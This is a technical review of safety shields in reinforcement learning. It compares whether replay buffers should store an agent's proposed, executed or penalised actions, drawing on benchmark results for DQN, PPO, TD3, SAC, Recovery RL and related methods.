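When the proposed action is recorded, the agent attributes most of the poor outcome to dash. When the executed action is recorded, it attributes all of the poor outcome to brake, although proposals to dash caused about 95% of the braking. In the second case, the preference for dash does not change. The probability of dash falls only because turning becomes more attractive, and it would not fall if all the safe actions were equally good. Q-learning avoids this problem because it is off-policy.

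Discrete PPO still did poorly when penalised records for the blocked actions were added. With paired records and random substitutes, it earned −0.38 and the shield intervened on 32% of steps. Continuous PPO also did worst with executed records. With random substitutes, it earned −0.43 and the shield intervened on 86% of steps, compared with −0.39 and 23% with proposed records.

The next table shows the average quadrotor reward in Krasowski across all five set-ups, across the two versions of PPO, and across the three off-policy methods.

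| Substitute and record | All five | PPO (two) | DQN, TD3 and SAC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random, executed | −0.25 | −0.43 | −0.13 |
| Random, proposed | −0.18 | −0.26 | −0.13 |
| Random, penalised proposed | −0.16 | −0.20 | −0.14 |
| Random, paired | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.15 |
| Projection, executed | −0.27 | −0.44 | −0.15 |
| Projection, proposed | −0.24 | −0.33 | −0.18 |
| Projection, penalised proposed | −0.21 | −0.29 | −0.15 |
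| Projection, paired | −0.24 | −0.37 | −0.15 |

In the first column, executed records come last for both kinds of substitute, but in the last column they tie for first. With random substitutes, executed records trail proposed ones by about 0.07 on the five-way average, and discrete PPO alone accounts for about 0.06 of that. The DQN's own results give no reason to avoid storing executed actions, even though the overall average favors proposed ones.

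The pendulum results show the same split between PPO and the off-policy methods. With projection and the executed action stored, continuous PPO scored −1.14 and discrete PPO −0.52, while none of the three off-policy methods fell below −0.10 in any shielded condition.

### A substitute that the agent cannot choose

The benchmark has no executed or paired records for the fallback controller, because the controller may take an action the agent cannot choose. For example, if the water tank's agent can only open or close the valve and the fallback controller sets it half open, the DQN has no output for the executed action.

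Storing whichever of the agent's available actions is nearest to the executed one would be a mistake. Labelling the half-open valve "closed" would credit a closed valve with water that came through an open one. Storing the proposed action can misdescribe only a blocked action, but storing the nearest one misdescribes an allowed action in both the shielded and the unshielded process, so it distorts a value the agent relies on.

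A designer could instead add an output for the fallback and let the agent choose it like any other action. The record of the executed action is then accurate, and the masked maximum can include the fallback. This works if the controller's response depends only on what the agent can observe.

Masking can fail in two ways if the agent cannot choose the fallback action. The shield might block every action the agent can choose, leaving the masked maximum with no actions to compare. Or the fallback may be better than any allowed action, in which case a maximum that omits it will undervalue the state. Storing the proposed action handles both cases, because the blocked action takes on the fallback's value. A small penalty for blocked actions still works, but in states where the shield blocks every choice, it also lowers the value of the state and of the states that lead to it.

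For a DQN whose shield uses an outside controller, the practical choice is therefore whether to store the proposed action with or without a penalty, unless the designer extends the DQN's action set. In the benchmark, the version with the penalty had fewer shield interventions and about the same reward.

### What two control tasks leave untested

Without a mask, storing the executed action leaves the agent in the two-state example proposing dash forever, but the benchmark's DQN did not have this problem. The benchmark tests masking as a separate arm, so the DQN that stored executed actions presumably took the maximum over all actions. A new network's outputs are usually close to zero, which is too optimistic for a task where all rewards are negative. Even so, the shield intervened on at most 1% of test steps.

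A likely reason is that the shield does not always block the drone's actions. A thrust setting that is unsafe near the edge of the safe region may be harmless in the middle, so the buffer contains many records of it. The network can apply what it learns from them to nearby states where the shield blocks the same setting. In the example, dash exists in only one state and the shield always blocks it, so no record gives the network any information about it.

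Many practical shields resemble the example more closely. A rule that forbids a vehicle from entering a junction on a red light always blocks the same action in that situation. Entering on green has very different consequences, and the network would have to learn the difference without a single record of entering on red. The benchmark has no task of this kind, where an unmasked agent that stores executed actions should be most at risk.

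The low intervention rates also limit what we can learn from the DQN results. If an agent stops proposing blocked actions early in training, it stores the same data under every scheme from then on. A harder test would keep encouraging the agent to propose blocked actions, for example with a task whose best route runs along the boundary of the safe set, or with a reward that favours a forbidden action.

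The choice of fallback also matters, although in the quadrotor task the fallback controller gave the DQN almost the same reward as random substitutes did. If a driving agent's shield stopped the car at every intervention, both proposed and executed records would fill the buffer with poor outcomes, and the agent would see few examples of good driving near other cars. The benchmark also leaves out fictitious transitions, so it provides no evidence on the two-buffer driving agent's scheme.

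### Ranked actions and penalties in a grid world

Alshiekh and colleagues tested what an agent should learn about a blocked action in addition to the executed one. Their agent used a table of Q-values to move a robot north, south, east or west through a grid, and earned a reward for visiting coloured regions in a set order. They used two grids, both with walls. The 9 by 9 grid also had four bombs, and the robot could not stay on a bomb for more than two consecutive steps. The 15 by 9 grid had an opponent that circled the centre.

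The experiments in the larger grid compared lists of one and three ranked actions, with and without a penalty for blocked actions. Without the penalty, the agent in effect learned from both an executed record and a proposed record of the same step. The penalty replaced the proposed record with a punishment.

Only the agent that submitted three ranked actions and received no penalty found the best path. The agents that submitted one action or received penalties settled on worse paths. This appears to contradict the theory that penalties in a table of converged values do not change the values of allowed actions. Alshiekh and colleagues do not explain the result.

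One possible cause is a lack of exploration. The robot earns its reward only after completing the whole route, so it needs to try many paths before it learns which is shortest. An agent without penalties keeps proposing moves into walls, and each time the shield executes the next safe move in the agent's ranking, which adds variety to the paths it tries. Penalties push the blocked moves to the bottom of the ranking, so the agent may settle sooner on the first route that works. An agent that submits only one action gets less variety from its mistakes, because the shield chooses the substitute by a fixed rule.

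Another possibility is that the agent lacked some of the information the shield used. Suppose its table lists the robot's position but not the opponent's, so a move through the centre is safe on some visits and blocked on others. The move is worth 5 when allowed, but the shield blocks it on one visit in five, with a penalty that sets the target to −10. The estimate then settles near 0.8 × 5 − 0.2 × 10 = 2, and the agent would prefer a detour worth 4. If a blocked move instead received the outcome of its substitute, say 4, the estimate would be 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 4 = 4.8, and the agent would keep to the short route.

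This explanation would account for the harm in a world with a moving opponent. But the framework of Alshiekh and colleagues requires the agent to observe the shield's state, so the explanation applies only if the implementation did not meet that requirement. Chance may also have contributed to the result, since they do not state how many runs each curve represents or how much the runs varied.

In the smaller grid, a shielded agent with three ranked actions and penalties reached the maximum reward and learned faster than an unshielded agent. An unshielded agent with large penalties for unsafe actions never reached the maximum. The comparison did not include a shielded agent without penalties, so it cannot show whether penalties helped the shielded agent or merely did no harm.

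Their two experiments with deep Q-networks compared shielded agents with unshielded ones but did not vary which action was stored. In one, a car had to drive clockwise around a block. The network received the car's position and heading and chose among eight new headings, while the shield checked for walls within 60 pixels. The shielded agent, which was not punished for blocked actions, never crashed and learned faster than the unshielded agent, which was still crashing at the end of training.

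The other experiment used *Seaquest*, an Atari game in which a submarine collects divers and must surface before its oxygen runs out. The shield forced the submarine to surface in time and stopped it from surfacing without divers while it had enough oxygen. Alshiekh and colleagues treated the DQN as a black box, and the shield changed only the actions that broke these rules. An unmodified DQN stores the action it proposed, so the experiment probably tested storing proposed actions on a task with screen images as input. The shielded agent obeyed both rules and scored about as well as the unshielded one. This result is mildly reassuring for designers who attach a shield as a wrapper, but the effect of storing proposed actions would be hard to see if the shield seldom intervened.

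They also trained tabular Q-learning and Sarsa agents on the water tank. All of them reached an optimal policy, and the shielded agents got there much sooner. Since the Q-learning agents reached one with and without a shield, this experiment provides no evidence that any choice of what to store prevents an agent from finding the best policy.

### Penalties for every blocked action in Snake

If the shield will be removed after training, the agent must learn to avoid unsafe actions itself. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* tests whether a deep Q-learning agent can learn this from penalties in a two-player version of the computer game Snake. The agent steers one snake, and a collision with the opponent's snake breaks the safety rule.

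The shield in this study estimates risk instead of guaranteeing safety. For each available action, it calculates the lowest probability of a violation within the next k steps if the agent takes that action. It blocks any action whose risk exceeds that of the safest action by too much, so at least one action always remains, even when every option is dangerous.

The shield is preemptive, so an agent with an ordinary shield learns only from records of executed actions. The informed shield adds penalties for blocked actions, so comparing the two shields is close to comparing those records with and without the penalties.

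Shielded agents always performed better than unshielded ones during training, but in most experiments their final policies were less safe than those of unshielded agents. This happened with both informed and ordinary shields, and the study concludes that the shield should stay on after training.

The penalties covered every blocked action in the states the agent visited, including actions it would never have proposed, so a lack of penalty records for those actions can't explain the result. A more likely explanation is that the agent had little experience of dangerous states. The shield steers the snake away from danger early, so the network trains on few positions in which a collision is close. Once the shield is gone, a single error can take the snake into such a position, where the network's estimates are poor. An unshielded agent has reached such positions many times and has learned from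 real collisions.

The shield's relative threshold may contribute. When all moves are risky, the shield allows the least risky one without a penalty. The agent therefore learns from the penalties which moves are worse than others, but not to avoid such positions. It learns that only from collisions, which are rarer under the shield.

In the quadrotor benchmark, by contrast, the DQN almost stopped triggering the shield under most of the records. In a test episode without interventions, the agent would have been just as safe without the shield. A low average intervention rate is weaker evidence that the agent is safe on its own, because at a rate of 0.01, an episode of 100 steps contains one intervention on average, and that one may have prevented a crash. Before removing a shield, a designer should therefore test the agent from starting positions close to the danger and count the episodes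 with at least one intervention.

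## Evidence from critics with continuous actions

The DQN experiments barely test an agent that keeps proposing actions missing from its buffer. Research on continuous actions, such as steering angles and motor torques, provides more evidence about this case. A DQN has one output per action, so it can't represent infinitely many actions. DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), its refinement TD3, and SAC add a second network that chooses the action. They keep the replay buffer and the learned Q-function, so their designers also have to decide which action to store.

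### A policy that follows the critic's slope

In these methods, the Q-function is known as the *critic*. It takes a state and an action as inputs and returns one value. The policy network, or *actor*, takes a state s and outputs an action μ(s). This output replaces DQN's maximum in the learning target:

r + γ · Q(s′, μ(s′))

*Benchmarking Actor-Critic Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Robotics Control with Action Constraints* (Kasaura, Miura and colleagues, 2023) explains how DDPG trains the actor. The algorithm computes the slope of the critic's value estimate with respect to the action, at the actor's own output, then adjusts the actor's weights to move that output in the direction that raises the estimate. TD3 and SAC train two critics and use the lower estimate, which limits overestimation. SAC's actor outputs a probability distribution over actions and receives a bonus for keeping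 it spread out.

The car in the earlier example may steer at most 20 degrees to either side, and its shield reduces any larger angle to 20. Steering *a* degrees to the right has a value of 10 − (*a* − 5)²/100, so the best angle is 5 degrees. The actor proposes 30 degrees, and the shield executes 20, which has a value of 7.75.

If the buffer stores executed actions, the critic learns values only for angles between −20 and 20 degrees, but the actor's update uses the critic's slope at 30. The critic has no data there, so its estimate is untrained, like the DQN's estimate for "dash". If the estimated values happen to fall as the angle increases, the actor returns to the safe range. If they rise, the actor proposes even larger angles, but the shield still executes 20 degrees, so no record corrects the error.

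Kasaura and colleagues note that several earlier studies used a baseline that trains the critic on executed actions but updates the actor using the critic's values for proposed actions. They consider this unprincipled because a critic trained on executed actions has no well-defined value for a blocked one. To avoid the mismatch, both updates must use the same kind of action, either proposed or executed.

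### The shield in the environment or in the policy

*Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection* (Hannah Markgraf et al., *Transactions on Machine Learning Research*, March 2026) compares treating the shield as part of the environment, as in the shielded process, with treating it as the last layer of the policy.

| | Shield in the environment | Shield in the policy |
|---|---|---|
| Action the critic learns from | Proposed | Executed |
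| Next action in the learning target | Proposed | Executed |
| Where the actor reads the critic's slope | At the proposed action | At the executed action, then back through the projection |

Markgraf and colleagues prove that both versions have the same optimal state values if the safe set is convex, which gives every proposal a single nearest safe action. Hunt and colleagues have a corresponding result for discrete actions. However, Markgraf and colleagues caution that agents with continuous actions rarely find the optimum.

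They also prove that the choice makes no difference for on-policy methods whose critic estimates the value of states rather than actions, such as A2C. Both versions make identical updates if they start from the same weights. Both use the probability of the *proposed* action in the policy update, which Gros and colleagues had shown gives an unbiased gradient. Treating the shield as part of an on-policy agent therefore doesn't justify replacing the proposed action's probability with the executed action's.

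For TD3, *action aliasing* affects the two versions differently. Aliasing occurs when many unsafe proposals lead to the same safe action and therefore to the same next state and reward. In the steering example, proposals of 25, 30 and 50 degrees all result in 20 degrees. A critic trained on proposed actions learns a value of 7.75 for each of them, so its slope at 30 degrees is zero. The actor therefore gets no signal to reduce the angle, even though steering 5 degrees would be worth 10.

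Placing the shield in the policy doesn't solve this. The critic's slope at 20 degrees is −0.3, which correctly indicates that a smaller angle is better. But the chain rule multiplies this slope by the rate at which the executed angle changes with the proposed one. That rate is zero when the proposed angle is 30 degrees, so the product is also zero.

If an action has several components, projection removes only the part of the slope that is perpendicular to the boundary of the safe set. An agent driving a car at its steering limit could still learn to adjust the throttle. At a corner, where several limits apply at once, projection removes the slope in more directions. A fixed fallback removes it in every direction because, as *Safe Online Learning via Smooth Safety-Structured Policy Composition* (2026) points out, the executed action does not depend on the policy when the shield intervenes.

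Markgraf and colleagues argue that aliasing does less harm when the shield is in the environment, because a learned critic is never perfectly flat and its errors may leave a small slope that leads the actor back toward safe actions. When the actor's gradient instead passes through the projection, the projection's exact derivative is zero in the directions it removes, so the actor gets no gradient in those directions.

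### Results with and without penalties

To test this, they trained TD3 on four simulated tasks: balancing a pendulum, stabilising a quadrotor, steering a robot around obstacles and managing a building's energy use. They did seven training runs per setting and tested each run on ten random seeds.

They also tested three remedies based on the squared distance between the proposed and executed actions. With the shield in the environment, they subtracted this distance from the reward. With the shield in the policy, they either added it directly to the actor's loss or used the penalty critic, the separate network described earlier. The table gives mean returns, where values closer to zero are better. For each remedy, it shows the best result from four penalty weights.

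| Task | Environment | Environment, reward penalty | Policy | Policy, distance loss | Policy, penalty critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | −11.5 | −13.2 | −10.5 | −8.1 | −7.5 |
| Quadrotor | −49.4 | −42.8 | −66.3 | −49.3 | −44.3 |
| Navigation | −34.2 | −32.7 | −51.3 | −26.1 | −31.0 |
| Energy | −16.1 | −18.7 | −26.5 | −13.6 | −12.6 |

Without a remedy, the version that learns from proposed actions did better on every task except the pendulum. Several runs with the shield in the policy failed to converge. With a remedy, at least one policy version matched or beat the penalised environment version on each task, according to the paper's statistical tests. The standard deviations in the table range from about 5 to 23, and picking the best of four weights favours the remedies. Training with the shield in the policy took roughly 3 to 12 times as long because it required differentiating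 through the projection.

This comparison changes both the stored action and the actor's update, so it can't isolate the effect of the stored action. It shows that storing executed actions requires a suitable actor update, and that even a mathematically correct update can stall.

The reward penalty had mixed effects. On the quadrotor, the largest penalty weight cut interventions from 194 per episode to 46 and improved the return. On the energy task, the two largest weights eliminated interventions but lowered the return from −16.1 to −23.1 and −20.9. On the navigation task, the largest weight increased interventions from 84 to 97 per episode and lowered the return to −48.1.

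In TD3, the penalty on a blocked action can also lower the value of the safe action before it, which the earlier tabular analysis ruled out for Q-learning. Q-learning's target uses the value of the best next action, so penalties on other actions do not affect it. TD3's target uses the value of the action that the actor would propose next, including any penalty if that action is blocked. This may explain part of the lost return, although Markgraf and colleagues did not test it separately.

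### Ways to keep a useful slope

Kasaura and colleagues benchmarked TD3 and SAC on simulated robots whose action limits are known in advance. Training the actor and critic on proposed actions worked about as well as specialised algorithms. Differentiating through the projection did no better than this simple method and could take much longer. Storing proposed actions is therefore a strong baseline for these agents, despite aliasing.

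Changing how the shield chooses the substitute action can reduce the aliasing. Kasaura and colleagues propose *radial squashing*, which shrinks every proposal towards the centre of the safe set. In the steering example, 30 degrees becomes 18.1 and 50 becomes 19.7, so different proposals still lead to different executed actions. But 10 degrees, which was already safe, becomes 9.2. The proposed and executed actions differ on almost every step, so it matters which one the buffer stores even when the proposal is already safe.

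*Escaping from Zero Gradient* (2021) stores executed actions and changes how the actor learns. Its algorithm computes the critic's slope at the executed action, finds the safe action furthest along that slope, and moves part of the way towards it. In the car example, that safe action is 40 degrees from the executed angle of 20, so with a step of 5% the target would be 20 − 0.05 × 40 = 18 degrees. The algorithm then trains the actor to output 18 instead of 30. This update doesn't use the critic's value for a blocked action or the derivative of the projection.

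Recent systems also store the executed action, but they give the actor a training signal that relabelling the record alone would not. *SAFTER* (2026) trains SAC's critics on the executed action, passes the next proposal through the shield before computing the target, and includes the projection in the actor's gradient. One of its ablations keeps the same executed action but passes the slope through the projection as if the shield had not altered the proposal. In the steering example, this would preserve the slope of −0.3 and move the actor towards smaller angles. *Robust Koopman Control Barrier Filters for Safe Actor-Critic Reinforcement Learning* instead adds a penalty for unsafe proposals to the actor's loss.

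### What happened when Recovery RL lost its relabelling

The most direct evidence for storing the proposed action comes from *Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2020). The agent has a SAC policy for the task and a separate recovery policy for safety. A *safety critic* estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation. If the estimate for the task policy's proposed action is too high, the recovery policy acts instead.

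The algorithm stores each step in two buffers. The task policy's buffer pairs the proposed action with the reward and next state, even when the recovery policy acted. The second buffer stores the executed action and whether a violation occurred, and is used to train the safety critic and recovery policy. The task policy therefore learns from data on the shielded process, while the safety critic learns from data on the unshielded one.

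Thananjeyan and colleagues argue that without relabelling, the task policy would not learn what its proposed actions led to and might keep proposing the same unsafe ones. They tested this on a simulated robot arm that had to lift a red block without toppling its neighbours. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

This ablation changes the stored action but keeps the shield, so it is more informative than a comparison between whole systems. However, it covers one task, and the agent without relabelling still used SAC's ordinary actor update, a mismatch because that update uses the critic's gradient at actions missing from the buffer. The experiment shows that storing executed actions can fail badly in this setting, but not that it would fail with a corrected actor update.

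In the quadrotor benchmark by Krasowski and colleagues, TD3 and SAC did about as well with executed records as with proposed ones. One possible reason for the difference from the robot arm result is that the critic in the quadrotor task extrapolated well enough to guide the actor back to safe actions. Another is that the robot arm has to work close to other blocks, where the shield may intervene often. Neither explanation has been tested directly.

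The safety critic has a related problem because it must evaluate proposals that the agent will not execute. If it wrongly rejects an action, the agent may never gain the experience that would correct it. Recovery RL therefore pretrains the critic on data that include violations, and performance fell sharply without this step. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025) describes the same gap in safety critics trained only on a safe policy's actions. The shield later needs their estimates for task actions that were probably absent from their training data. A shield that learns from the agent's experience therefore needs data about unsafe actions even if the task critic does not.

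### Safety filters in on-policy training

Pham, De Magistris and Tachibana (2017), in *OptLayer*, varied the action used for learning on a simulated industrial arm. The arm had to reach a target without hitting an obstacle, and a projection layer corrected its unsafe movements. They used TRPO, an on-policy method, and counted the episodes needed to reach an average reward of 700.

| Action executed | Action used for learning | Episodes needed |
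|---|---|---|
| Proposed, without the shield | Proposed | 5,350 |
| Corrected by the shield | Proposed | 4,950 |
| Corrected by the shield | Executed | Not reached in 7,000 |
| Corrected by the shield | Proposed with a penalty, then executed | 3,250 |

Pham and colleagues suggest that the corrected actions were initially too far from the policy's proposals to represent the policy that TRPO was optimising. This supports the earlier explanation for PPO's poor results when trained on executed actions. Using both actions worked best, but that agent also received a penalty and made two updates from each set of data. Penalised proposed actions were not tested alone, so the gain can't be credited to using both actions.

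Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024), in *Safety Filtering While Training*, state that on-policy methods must store the proposed action, while off-policy methods may store either the proposed or the executed action. In the off-policy case, they suggest viewing the shield as an expert whose actions the agent can learn from. Their experiments don't test this advice because they use PPO, which is on-policy, and always store the proposed action. The experiments also show how the penalty affects an agent that later loses its shield.

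They trained agents to fly a simulated drone along a figure of eight, a task with a maximum return of 250. The shielded agents received a penalty proportional to the squared size of each correction and started every episode from a safe state.

| Training | Return with shield | Return without shield |
|---|---|---|
| No shield or penalty | 200.2 | 222.1 |
| Shield, penalty weight 0.1 | 212.6 | 11.2 |
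| Shield, penalty weight 1 | 214.1 | 31.2 |
| Shield, penalty weight 10 | 210.7 | 210.7 |
| Shield, penalty weight 100 | 202.4 | 202.3 |

A penalty weight of 1 gave the highest return with the shield but a very low one after the shield was removed. A weight of 10 preserved the average return after removal, though with a standard deviation of 50. A penalty that works well with the shield may therefore be much too small for an agent that has to fly without it. A high return without the shield also does not mean that the flight is safe, because every type of agent still violated the constraints, with fewer violations at larger weights.

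*FAITH* (2026) reports a related result for PPO with a learned shield. When the researchers stopped training the policy through the shield, its return fell because it had not adapted to the interventions. Like the drone study, this result supports training with the shield in place but provides little evidence about which action an off-policy buffer should store.

### What carries over to a DQN

An unmasked DQN that stores executed actions has the same missing-data problem. It may be more vulnerable than TD3 because it picks the action with the highest value among all its outputs, so one large overestimate can immediately change its choice. TD3's actor changes gradually and may never reach an overestimated action far from its current one.

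A DQN's mask corresponds to passing the next action through the shield in *SAFTER*, but a mask is stronger because it selects the best allowed action. A DQN can find that action by comparing every allowed action on a finite list. This search is difficult with continuous actions. *Curvature-Guided Safety Filters* (2026) notes that maximising a Q-function over a safe set is generally a nonconvex problem, so a search may stop at an action that is only locally best. Recovery RL's failure without relabelling is therefore a warning about unmasked DQNs, but it doesn't justify rejecting the storage of executed actions when the designer can use a mask.

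Action aliasing carries over to a DQN as ties between actions, but the zero-slope problem does not. If a DQN could choose 5, 20 or 30 degrees, storing proposed actions would give them values of 10, 7.75 and 7.75. The DQN would choose 5 because it has the highest value, without needing a slope between 30 and 5. If 20 were the best safe angle, however, 30 would tie with it.

A finer list makes such ties more common. With 21 angles from −50 to 50 degrees in steps of 5, the shield would replace six unsafe right turns with 20 degrees. If 20 is the best safe angle and the agent breaks ties at random, it will propose a blocked action on six out of seven greedy choices. The small penalty that breaks such ties doesn't need to grow with distance, because a DQN doesn't need a gradient over actions to get back to safe ones. Distance also wouldn't be defined for choices such as "brake" or "change lane".
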